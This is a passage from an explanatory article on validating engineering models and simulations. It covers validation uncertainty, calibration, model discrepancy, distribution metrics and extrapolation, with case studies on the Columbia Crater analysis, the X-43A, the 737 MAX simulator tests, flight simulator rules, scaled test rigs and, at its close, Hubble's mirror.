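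The inputs, above all the drag coefficient, contribute the most uncertainty. ASME recommends measuring drag better to reduce the input uncertainty from 5.89 metres to below 3, and using finer time steps to reduce the numerical uncertainty from 2.78 metres to below 1. Those improvements alone would not be enough, because the bound would still be about 10 metres if the difference between model and experiment stayed at 6.35. ASME is therefore right to add that the modellers must then look at the difference again.

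A model's measured error describes only the conditions of the test. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, a proposal by Blattnig, Green and colleagues at NASA, points out that engineers can validate a model only at a finite number of points. Any other use requires an inference from those points, which becomes harder to justify the further the new conditions are from the tested ones.

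### When poor measurements hide an error

A less precise experiment makes it harder for a model to fail. If the car maker had measured the stopping distance with a standard uncertainty of 5 metres instead of 1.2, the validation uncertainty would rise to 5.1 metres, and the model error could lie anywhere between −12.2 and +8.2 metres. The difference of two metres would be small compared with the uncertainty, and a careless report might call the agreement excellent. Even a car that took 46 metres to stop would count as consistent with the prediction of 38.

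For this reason, a comparison error *E* smaller than the validation uncertainty should not count as success. Under the workshop's procedure, it means only that the model error is probably within the "noise level" of the other errors, which also makes it hard to know how to improve the model. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023), a study of gas jets, calls such a case "ambiguous". For one of the jet's spreading rates, the comparison error was 0.71 times the validation uncertainty, mainly because the simulation had produced too few samples. Yet the study's separate test of whether a model is acceptable requires the comparison error to be smaller than the experimental uncertainty, so a less precise experiment would make that test easier to pass.

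Standard hypothesis tests can mislead in the same way. The analyst assumes that the model is correct and rejects it if the data would be very surprising on that assumption. Suppose the model is 4 metres too optimistic, and the analyst rejects it when *E* is more than two standard uncertainties from zero. The test detects the error about 73% of the time with the good measurements, but only about 11% of the time with the bad ones. A model may therefore pass the test only because the measurements are too uncertain to reveal a dangerous error.

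The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that poor data count against the model. The National Academies' chapter suggests testing whether the difference between model and reality exceeds the tolerance. The analyst can start by assuming that it does, and give up the assumption only if the data contradict it. Requiring the whole uncertainty interval to fit inside the safety margin has much the same effect. Even these methods are of little use when the data are too poor. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) observes that poor experimental data can hardly provide any useful information about a model's validity.

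### How fitting can hide a wrong model

When a simulation disagrees with a test, engineers often adjust its parameters until it agrees, which they call calibration. In the braking example they could lower the friction coefficient from 0.75 to 0.71, and the simulation would give exactly 40.0 metres. But perhaps the friction was right and the brakes take 0.29 seconds to build up pressure instead of 0.2. That would also give exactly 40.0 metres. The two explanations differ at other speeds:

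| Speed | Simulation with lower friction | Simulation with longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16.7 m | 17.1 m |
| 80 km/h | 40.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 130 km/h | 101.1 m | 99.1 m |

If the engineers choose the wrong explanation, the simulation will be too optimistic at either the low or the high speed, and they cannot detect this from its perfect agreement at 80 km/h.

As in the earlier example of the twenty track runs, the engineers cannot cite the data they fitted the model to as proof that it is right. *Validation of imprecise probability models*, by Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, explains that calibration is meant to correct a model, while validation only measures how correct it is.

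New data are necessary but may not be enough. Twenty more stops at 80 km/h on the same track would agree with both versions of the simulation, so the new tests have to differ from the old ones in ways that distinguish the rival explanations. One useful check is to fit the model separately to different parts of the data. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that a wrong model may then produce incompatible parameters. If the longer delay is the real problem, the best-fitting friction coefficient will be about 0.68 at 50 km/h and 0.72 at 130 km/h. The road surface is the same in both tests, so the difference indicates a fault in the model.

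### Model discrepancy

Fitting treats every disagreement as a wrong parameter value or as noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a third possibility, that the model is wrong even with its best parameters. Their equation for the *i*-th observation, in the notation of Vaidyanathan (2014), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, is

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + e_i.$$

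For the car, $z_i$ is the stopping distance measured in run *i*, $x_i$ is the known conditions, such as speed and load, and $\theta$ is the unknown parameters, such as friction. The simulation's output is $\eta$, scaled by a factor $\rho$ that many later versions drop, and $e_i$ is the measurement noise. The new term is the model discrepancy $\delta(x_i)$, the difference between model and reality that remains even with the best parameter values. It can vary with the conditions, so a simulation may be accurate at 50 km/h but off by several metres at 130 km/h.

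Since nobody knows the shape of $\delta$, Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over whole curves. This prior usually expresses the expectation that the discrepancy changes smoothly as conditions change. The analyst then estimates the parameters and the discrepancy together. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on 695 measurements of radioactive ruthenium on the ground, made after a 1993 accident at a chemical plant in Tomsk, Russia. They calibrated a model of the plume with 10 to 25 of these measurements and checked its predictions at 670 other locations.

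A very simple machine shows what happens without the extra term. In O'Hagan's *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2014), a machine turns effort *x* into work *y*. The model assumes that $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction causes growing losses at higher effort, and the real output is $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. O'Hagan fitted the straight line to simulated measurements and obtained these estimates of $\beta$, with their standard deviations in brackets:

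| Range of effort in the data | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle row, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91, so more data make the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. The line fitted to 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 also predicts poorly. At an effort of 6, it predicts an output of 3.43, but the machine produces 3.00.

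In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this machine and showed that leaving out the discrepancy can make both parameter estimates and predictions biased and overconfident. When they added a discrepancy term with a Gaussian process prior, predictions within the range of the data were accurate. The efficiency estimate became much less certain, which is an improvement, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. To recover that value, they had to supply realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes increasingly negative as effort increases.

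An analyst cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy using the data alone. For any proposed efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes up the difference exactly. Even unlimited data, which would reveal the machine's true output throughout the tested range, would not determine the efficiency. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters and more robust for predicting the real system. Statisticians have since proposed many remedies, but *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that the parameters and the discrepancy still cannot be separated without assumptions about the form of the model's error.

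A discrepancy term is valuable in a safety case that stays within the tested conditions, where it corrects the prediction and gives a more realistic estimate of its uncertainty. It does not make the underlying model right. If most of the agreement with the track tests comes from the discrepancy term, the car maker is interpolating between those tests and should not cite the result as evidence that its simulation represents braking correctly.

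### Averages, distributions and rare events

So far the comparison has been between single numbers, but a car's stopping distance varies from one stop to the next. Suppose that the simulated and real cars both stop in 38 metres on average, and that their stopping distances are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for the simulated car and 2 metres for the real one. Although the averages match, the simulation predicts that about one stop in 32,000 will exceed 42 metres, while the real car exceeds that distance about once in 44 stops.

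To catch such differences, Ferson and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions. Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of simulated stops that are no longer than *x*, and $S_n(x)$ the same fraction for *n* real stops. Plotted against *x*, each rises from zero to one. The area metric is the area between the two curves:

$$d = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(x) - S_n(x)|\,dx$$

When there are as many simulated stops as real ones, one can calculate the area metric by hand by sorting both lists of distances, pairing them in order, and averaging the absolute differences. If the simulated distances are 37, 38, 38 and 39 metres and the real ones are 34, 37, 38 and 43 metres, both lists average 38 metres. The differences are 3, 1, 0 and 4 metres, so the area metric is 2 metres. One of the four real stops exceeds the 42-metre limit.

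The result is in metres, so it is easy to compare with a margin, and it doesn't depend on any choices by the analyst. If the simulation and the test each give a single value, the result is the difference between them. Sparse data doesn't make the model look better, as it does in a hypothesis test. For example, comparing one real stop of exactly 38 metres with a predicted distribution centred on 38 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, still gives 0.8 metres.

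Roy and Oberkampf use the area metric to judge a hypothetical nozzle that must produce a thrust of at least 2,600 newtons. They widen the predicted distribution by 45.3 newtons in each direction for model error, which they extrapolate from area metrics at lower pressures, and by another 36.8 newtons for numerical error. The probability that the nozzle falls short is then between 0 and 22%. That range is uncomfortably wide, but a decision-maker can see from it that the simulation has not shown the nozzle to be reliable.

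The area metric is not very sensitive to small differences in the tails of the distributions, where the dangerous events are. Ferson and colleagues list this among its advantages, but it is a serious weakness for safety claims. Suppose the real car behaves exactly like the simulated one, except that in one stop out of a thousand a fault adds 20 metres. The area metric is then 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 metres. That looks like very close agreement, but the car breaks the 42-metre limit more than thirty times as often as the simulation predicts.

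No comparison of distributions will find this fault unless it occurs during the tests. A hundred track runs would miss it about nine times out of ten, and the car maker would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A better plan is to study the rare event directly, for example by provoking the fault on purpose and measuring the stops that follow. Engineers can also use a limited number of real runs to correct a simulated failure rate. They should state how far to trust any simulated rate. SAE International's *Use of Model Verification and Validation in Product Reliability and Confidence Assessments* (2020) requires a quantified confidence value alongside any reliability figure from a model that its users want to call "verified and validated".

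A model can also match the real system's overall distribution but be wrong under particular conditions, because its errors cancel across conditions. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and winter temperatures in summer, yet produces exactly the right distribution of temperatures over a year. Similarly, a braking simulation that swapped its results for wet and dry roads could match the overall spread of stopping distances in a mixed set of tests.

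Another method avoids this problem and also works when every test has different conditions. For each run, the analyst finds the percentile of the measured stopping distance within the simulation's predicted distribution for that run. If the predictions are right, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If five of twenty runs fall above the 95th percentile, where a correct model would put about one, the simulation underestimates how often long stops occur.

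Before using any of these measures, the analyst has to know what the curves represent. According to a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, a model whose predicted curve coincides with the experimental one is perfect if both curves show real variation between repeated tests. If the curves show only uncertainty about a single fixed value, the model probably has some error, because two equally vague estimates can coincide while the true values differ.

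The choice of method can change the answer. In *Thermal challenge problem*, Hills, Dowding and Swiler compared different analysts' approaches to the same validation problem, which concerned heat and included a regulatory requirement. All the approaches predicted that the system would fail the requirement, but their estimates of the probability of failure differed by a factor of ten. If the requirement had allowed a failure probability within that range, the verdict would have depended on who did the analysis. A car maker should therefore commit to its error measure and tolerance before anyone sees the track results.

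## Conditions outside those in which the model was checked

The inputs to a braking simulation, such as speed, friction, load and brake temperature, form the axes of a space. Each track test is a point in this space, and the simulation's domain of validity is the region around those points where the tests give good reason to trust the simulation.

Interpolation means predicting what happens under conditions between those tested. If the simulated stopping distance is within two metres of the real car's at 60 and at 80 km/h, the simulation is probably about as accurate at 70, because stopping distance normally changes smoothly with speed. Extrapolation means predicting what happens beyond the tested conditions, where the engineers have tests on only one side.

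The domain is often smaller than a list of ranges suggests. Suppose the engineers test the empty car at up to 130 km/h but the fully loaded car only at up to 50 km/h. They could truthfully report that they tested speeds up to 130 km/h and loads up to the maximum. A fully loaded car at 130 km/h is within both ranges but far from every test. With more inputs, a trip is also more likely to leave the tested range of at least one. If a trip has a 90% chance of staying within the tested range of each of ten independent inputs, it has only a 35% chance of staying within all ten ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

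Extrapolation is risky mainly because something that made no difference in the tests can start to matter. Suppose the simulation uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 for wet roads and matches the car perfectly in tests at up to 70 km/h. Above 80 km/h, the tyres ride up on a film of water and the coefficient falls to 0.1. For a stop from 100 km/h, the simulation predicts 84 metres, but the car needs about 198. No one could have found this error from the test results, which all matched the simulation exactly.

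Some extrapolations are nevertheless very reliable. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because their model matches past eclipses and because they also have good reason to think that gravity will keep working the same way and that nothing else will disturb the Moon's orbit much. An engineer who extrapolates in a safety case needs a similar reason to believe that the same mechanism still governs the result.

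### Crater and the foam that struck Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the impact on film the next day and tried to estimate the damage. The wing had two kinds of heat protection, tiles on its underside and panels of reinforced carbon along its leading edge, and the engineers analysed them separately.

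For the tiles they used Crater, a Boeing program that calculates how deep a piece of debris will penetrate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives its equation:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V - V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here *p* is the depth of penetration, and *L*, *d* and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. *V* is the perpendicular component of the projectile's velocity, and $V^*$ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's compressive strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Engineers developed the original equation in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids, and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They normally used it on launch day to assess small debris, usually ice from the tank.

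The tests behind Crater used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, fired or dropped at single tiles. Nobody had tested anything larger, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Boeing's analysts made two estimates of the foam's volume, and the larger was 640 times that of the biggest test projectile. The Board's own best estimate was 400 times the projectile's volume.

| Input | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
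|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

Three of the five values are well within the tested range, but the size of the foam is so far outside it that this hardly matters. In the equation, the penetration depth of a projectile of a given shape is proportional to its diameter, however large it is. For the same density, velocity and tile, the equation predicts that the cylinder representing the foam (6 inches across and 20 long) would go about 11 times as deep as the largest test cylinder (3/8 of an inch across and 3 long). No test supported that factor, and none had tried a projectile big enough to hit several tiles at once,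 as the foam was.

The engineer who ran Crater had been trained on the program but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. If the prediction was right, hot gas might reach the aluminium underneath and burn through it during re-entry.

The team discounted the prediction because Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in tests with small projectiles, and because its equation ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason had some merit, since a strong layer should resist a large piece of foam as well as a small one. But the team relied on judgement to conclude that the layer would resist this piece.

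The first reason was much weaker. Engineers called Crater "conservative" because it had overestimated the damage from small projectiles. The Board points out that the program's precision outside its validated limits was unknown, so even the direction of its error was uncertain. The team could have decided that Crater did not apply to such a large piece of foam, which would have left it with no usable analysis of the tiles, or treated the prediction as a serious warning. Instead, it kept the prediction but discounted it, using a bias that engineers had observed only in projectiles hundreds of times smaller.

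Pictures of the wing in orbit might have settled the question. Engineers asked for them, but NASA's managers declined to request any. According to the Board, nobody fully explained the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties to the managers.

### The carbon leading edge

The fatal hole was in the leading edge, so the accident did not show whether Crater was right about the tiles. For the leading edge's carbon panels, the team had used a different, Crater-like formula that was meant to help designers decide how thick the panels should be. Engineers had checked that formula in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long.

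The formula indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. A separate analysis of the debris's path included one scenario in which it hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team concluded, without further calculation, that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no other analysis of the panels.

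The foam was less dense than the ice cylinders, but it was also much larger. From their dimensions, the cylinders must have weighed about 0.07 pounds. A 1,200-cubic-inch block of foam at the density in the Crater analysis weighs 1.67 pounds, more than 20 times as much. The team was extrapolating in both density and size, but the reason it gave addressed only density, which was the reassuring difference.

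In July 2003 investigators fired a block of foam of that weight at a real leading-edge panel from a large compressed-air gun. Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues report in *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* that the foam struck at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, and made a hole about 16 inches square. This showed that foam could breach a panel at the speed estimated for Columbia, contrary to the long-standing belief that foam was no threat to the carbon. The shot did not directly test the team's conclusion about 21 degrees, because its angle was about four degrees steeper.

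The firing test was itself a model of the accident, and it differed from the accident in at least one obvious way. The gun stood in ordinary air, while Columbia was at about 66,000 feet, where the air pressure is roughly one fifteenth as high. *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort*, by Melis, Pereira and colleagues, describes how NASA checked whether this mattered by firing small foam cylinders at force sensors at both pressures, at 600 to 800 feet per second. In thin air the foam broke up differently as it rebounded, but the forces on the target were virtually identical. This check was also an extrapolation, because it used small pieces of foam to justify a test with a large one. But it examined the specific difference that worried the investigators, whereas nobody had examined the difference in foam size during the flight.

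Melis and colleagues also fired foam at four small strips of the carbon material. At 397 feet per second they found no damage, even with ultrasound. At 555 and 600 feet per second the strips partly fractured, and at 695 the strip broke in two. An engineer who had seen only the slowest test would have had no damage to extrapolate from and might have concluded that foam was harmless.

After the accident, NASA and Boeing developed a more detailed computer model of the panels, based on measured properties of foam and carbon. Fasanella and colleagues found that it reproduced the size and approximate shape of the hole from the July test. NASA wanted to use the model to predict the smallest impacts that would cause damage, from ice and other debris as well as foam. The July test had caused the most damage of any test so far, so it was poor evidence about how small an impact could cause damage. NASA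 therefore needed the further impact tests on foams, ice and other materials that Melis and colleagues describe.

### The X-43A's borrowed models

NASA had lost another vehicle in June 2001, partly because it used a rocket in conditions unlike those of the rocket's usual flights. The vehicle was the X-43A, an uncrewed research aircraft meant to fly at more than five times the speed of sound after a booster adapted from the first stage of the Pegasus rocket brought it up to speed. To stay within the weight limit of the aircraft that carried it, the booster had to fly a lower path than Pegasus, through denser air. Near the speed of sound, the pressure of the oncoming air was about 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight.

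About 11.5 seconds after release, the vehicle began to roll from side to side, further each time. Its rudder stalled, and the vehicle went out of control. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) attributes the failure to a control system designed with inaccurate models, some inherited from Pegasus and some made for the new booster. For example, engineers had made an error entering wind-tunnel data and had not modelled how heat protection changed the vehicle's outer shape.

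The models had overstated the gain margin, which is how much more strongly the control system could react before it became unstable. NASA required a margin of 6 decibels, a factor of about 2. For roll, the models had predicted 8 decibels, a factor of about 2.5, but the corrected models gave less than 2 decibels, a factor of about 1.26.

Even the corrected models predicted a stable flight. Investigators could reproduce the accident only when they also allowed for uncertainty in the models' inputs. Some of the errors would have been errors on any flight path, so the accident was only partly a case of extrapolation. But the Board considered the higher air pressure a major factor, and a flight at lower pressure might well have had enough margin to stay stable despite the same errors, leaving them unnoticed. In that case, a long record of successful Pegasus flights would have been weak evidence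 that the models were accurate enough for the X-43A.

### The alerts missing from the 737 MAX tests

An important condition may be missing from a table of validated ranges because the testers never varied it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018 as Lion Air flight 610, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019 as Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

Boeing had given the aircraft a function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. As part of its safety assessment, Boeing had pilots respond in a flight simulator to MCAS activating when it should not.

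*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing ran these tests. Boeing made the simulated stabiliser move at the rate and for the time that MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the movement, regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

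The cause mattered on the real flights because the same faulty sensor reading also set off several warnings. The control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong and which procedure to follow while the nose repeatedly went down.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and supported Boeing's decision to classify the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", with less demanding safety requirements.

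A different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier and landed safely after switching off the motor, so pilots could survive the failure. But the NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. The crew of the second Lion Air flight countered the automatic movements more than 20 times in about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the motor off, but it was on again shortly before the crash.

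The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Boeing's simulator tests were a good model of a rarer event, in which the stabiliser moves by itself and everything else in the cockpit is normal. Repeating the tests with hundreds of pilots would not have helped, because every pilot would have faced the stabiliser problem without the other alerts. Checking the stabiliser's speed and range of movement against the real aircraft would not have helped either, since Boeing had set the simulator to match them.

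Engineers can find such omissions by starting from the physical fault and tracing all its effects, instead of starting from the hazard they want to study. The NTSB asked the FAA to require that manufacturers, when they assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure, consider every alert that could accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots. These assumptions are harder to validate than stopping distances, and the FAA and industry had already noted in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

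### Flight simulators that show their limits

Software can make the limits of a model's domain hard to overlook. After the Columbia accident, a NASA team recommended a standard for models and simulations. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, lists preventing users from entering out-of-bounds values as one of the standard's aims. Blocking such values would have stopped the Crater analysis. In an emergency, though, engineers may prefer a doubtful estimate to none, as long as they can see how doubtful it is.

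Airline pilots train for emergencies in flight simulators, and a simulator that behaves unlike the aircraft can teach them the wrong reactions. The FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, its rule for qualifying simulators, therefore requires operators to compare each simulator with data from the real aircraft, preferably from flight tests, and sets a tolerance for each quantity. These are some of them:

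| Manoeuvre | Permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5 degrees of pitch, 20 feet of height |
| Normal climb | 3 knots of airspeed; 100 feet per minute or 5% of the rate of climb |
| Emergency descent | 5 knots of airspeed; 300 feet per minute or 5% of the rate of descent |
| Stopping on a wet runway | 200 feet or 10% of the distance |

When the rule gives two values, the operator may usually use the looser one. The take-off comparison runs from brake release to a height of at least 200 feet, once with a nearly full load and once with a light one.

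The rule also forbids programming a simulator so that its model is correct "only at the validation test points". Otherwise a manufacturer could adjust the simulator separately for each test. The simulator would pass every test, but nobody could interpolate between the test points.

Flight tests cover normal flying much better than they cover stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. During an earlier revision of the rule, companies asked the FAA to allow training in recovery from unusual attitudes wherever the simulator's models supported it, even without validation data. The FAA refused in its *part 60 QA* because too little was known about how aircraft behave beyond the limits of the flight tests. A model still produces output beyond those limits, so the companies' wording would have been a weak restriction.

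Congress later required airlines to train pilots in stalls and in recovering from "upsets", such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. This training reaches or exceeds the limits of the tested range, so the FAA had to extend what simulators could credibly represent. Since March 2019, the FAA's *FSTD Directive 2* (2016) has required even older simulators to have an additional qualification for this training. For full stalls, the model must cover angles of attack up to at least ten degrees beyond the one at which the pilot can clearly tell that the aircraft has stalled.

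The simulator must also show the instructor, during the manoeuvre, when it leaves its validated range. The FAA requires a display based on the angle of attack (how steeply the wings meet the air) and the sideslip (how far the air comes from one side). The display must indicate how much confidence the model deserves in each region, depending on whether its support there comes from flight tests or predictive methods. If a trainee recovers from a dive in a way that takes the simulator outside its validated range, the instructor knows that the real aircraft might have behaved differently. Some software monitors similarly check whether a model's assumptions still hold while a system is operating.

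The validated range shown on the display is less certain for stalls at high altitude or in a turn than for the take-off tests, because the FAA lets operators of older simulators rely on an expert pilot's judgement instead of measurements for those stalls. The two angles also describe only the aircraft's motion through the air, so in Boeing's MCAS tests a display like this could have shown a flight well within the validated range throughout without showing that the other alerts were missing.

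## Test rigs and scaled-down experiments

A physical test is also a test of a model if the thing tested, its surroundings or its inputs differ from those in service. Firing foam at the shuttle's wing panel was one such test, because the air was denser than in flight. A car maker that tests brakes on a bench uses real brakes without the airflow that cools them on the road. Unlike simulations, physical tests include effects nobody thought to program. But those effects may be much stronger or weaker than in the real system, especially in a scaled-down test.

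### Similarity and the ship model

A small model behaves like the full-size system if both have the same shape and the same values of certain dimensionless numbers, which are ratios without units that compare the forces at work. Two of them matter for the drag on a ship:

$$Fr = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Re = \frac{VL}{\nu}$$

Here *V* is the speed, *L* the length, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and $\nu$ the viscosity of the water. The Froude number *Fr* determines the pattern of waves the ship makes, and the Reynolds number *Re* determines the friction between the water and the hull.

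Suppose a ship 150 metres long travels at 10 m/s, and engineers tow a 6-metre, 1:25 scale model of it. To match the Froude number, they have to tow the model at one fifth of the ship's speed, or 2 m/s, because $\sqrt{25} = 5$. The model's Reynolds number is then 25 × 5 = 125 times too small. To match the Reynolds number instead, they would have to tow the model at 250 m/s, and its waves would be nothing like the ship's.

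Engineers therefore match the Froude number and calculate the friction separately. Suppose the model has 6 square metres of hull under water and a measured drag of 50 newtons. A standard formula for the friction on a flat plate gives 35 newtons at the model's Reynolds number, which leaves 15 newtons, mostly from making waves. This remainder grows with the cube of the scale, a factor of 15,625, so it is about 236 kilonewtons for the ship. The same formula gives about 273 kilonewtons of friction on the ship, for a total drag of 509 kilonewtons. Multiplying the measured 50 newtons by 15,625 would instead give 781 kilonewtons, more than 50% too high.

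The estimates of wave drag and friction need different support. The model's wave drag can be scaled up to the ship because their Froude numbers match. The friction estimate depends on the formula and on the assumption that a curved hull has about the same friction as a flat plate of the same length and area. Engineers can check this in trials with finished ships.

### Three rigs for one reactor

A reactor accident involves far more processes than the drag on a ship, and no rig can match all the dimensionless numbers at once. To decide which processes matter most, nuclear engineers use a phenomena identification and ranking table, in which experts list the processes in each phase of an accident and rank them by their effect on a safety measure, such as the amount of water covering the reactor core. The engineers then design a rig that preserves the important processes and assess how far it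 distorts the others.

Westinghouse's AP600 reactor needed such tests because its safety systems were new. After a pipe break, they use gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps to cool the core. Three rigs imitated the reactor: APEX in Oregon, ROSA in Japan and SPES-2 in Italy. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), APEX is a quarter of the plant's height, and events in it take half as long. As with the ship model, water that gravity drives through a quarter of the height moves half as fast, so it takes half the time.

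*System Scaling for the Westinghouse AP600 Pressurized Water Reactor* (Wulff and Rohatgi, 1998) assessed all three rigs for an accident in which a one-inch hole opens in a main coolant pipe. It divided the accident into five phases and calculated how much each process contributes to changes in pressure, temperature, flow or the amount of water. A process counted as important if its contribution was more than a tenth of the largest in the same equation. By this test, 75 of 127 processes were important.

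An important process counted as distorted if its relative contribution in a rig was less than half or more than twice its relative contribution in the reactor. For example, if boiling accounted for 20% of a pressure change in the reactor, anything from 10% to 40% in the rig would be acceptable. The factor of two is a matter of judgement, and raising it to three reduced the number of distortions by about half.

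Wulff and Rohatgi also applied their factor of two to an earlier analysis by Westinghouse, which covered two of the rigs:

| Rig | Distorted, out of 75 important processes | Distorted, out of 45 in Westinghouse's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| APEX | 23 | 12 |
| ROSA | 21 | not covered |
| SPES-2 | 11 | 15 |

The two analyses differ even on which rig is the better match. Wulff and Rohatgi argue that Westinghouse's analysis, and another by a US national laboratory, used too few dimensionless numbers, so that one number sometimes represented several processes and could hide a distortion. Their analysis seems more thorough, but the difference in results is a reason to be careful with any single count.

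APEX has the most distortions in the newer analysis, although *Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)* describes it as the most accurate geometric copy of the reactor's steam supply system. Geometric accuracy alone evidently does not prevent distortions. Most of APEX's 23 distortions come from a few common causes, especially how its designers scaled the low pressure. Twenty are conservative, meaning that they tend to leave less water in the rig's reactor vessel than in the real one, or to leave the water closer to boiling. The problem with SPES-2 is that its metal structure stores too much heat for its size.

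The rigs have different faults, so they can partly make up for each other. At least one rig reproduced each important process without distortion in every phase, with two exceptions. One had no effect on the lowest water level. The other was the flow of water into the reactor vessel from the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. In APEX too much water flows in, but more liquid also escapes through a valve, and scaling alone could not show which effect is larger. The rigs were worse at reproducing how water divides among the connected pipe loops. Only ROSA reproduced this correctly, and only for normal operation before the break.

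These tests were mainly used to validate a computer code that predicts how the full-size reactor behaves, so they did not directly show that the AP600 is safe. The NRC compared the code with tests from all three rigs and found that it simulated both the overall behaviour and the important processes acceptably. In such a comparison the code simulates the rig, including distortions such as excess metal or low pressure, so the distortions do not make the comparison unfair. They matter because a code can pass without being tested on an important process at close to its real strength. A code that predicts the behaviour of three differently distorted rigs, without new adjustments for each, is more credible than one that predicts the behaviour of a single rig.

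The ranking can also miss important effects. After oscillations appeared in the Oregon tests, NRC staff asked Westinghouse to address them in its ranking and scaling report. The NRC's earlier study, *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility*, had warned that ROSA's distortions become important in slow accidents and when the reactor behaves asymmetrically. An expert panel that considered only fast, symmetrical accidents might have had no reason to worry about the oscillations or the distortions.

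The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes an acceptable process for developing and assessing the computer models used in accident analysis. It followed a 1989 method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, and both emphasise the physical processes and use scaling analysis where data from the real plant are missing. The NRC (2006) issued the guide with a companion document for its reviewers. Companies had complained that the full process was too much work for small changes to an approved method, so NRC staff included a graded approach that allows a shorter version.

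Lin and Dinh object that the process leaves a lot of expert judgement implicit, including how people rank phenomena and decide whether data apply. Another panel might rank the same phenomena differently, and a reader would not know why. Calculating the ranking, as Wulff and Rohatgi did, makes it easier to check, although someone still has to choose the equations and the thresholds.

### Hubble's mirror

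A test on the real, full-size object can also mislead if engineers compare the object with a faulty standard. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror that was too flat towards its edge. The mirror should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (Allen, Angel and Shannon, 1990) traced the error to the equipment that the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had used to test the mirror.

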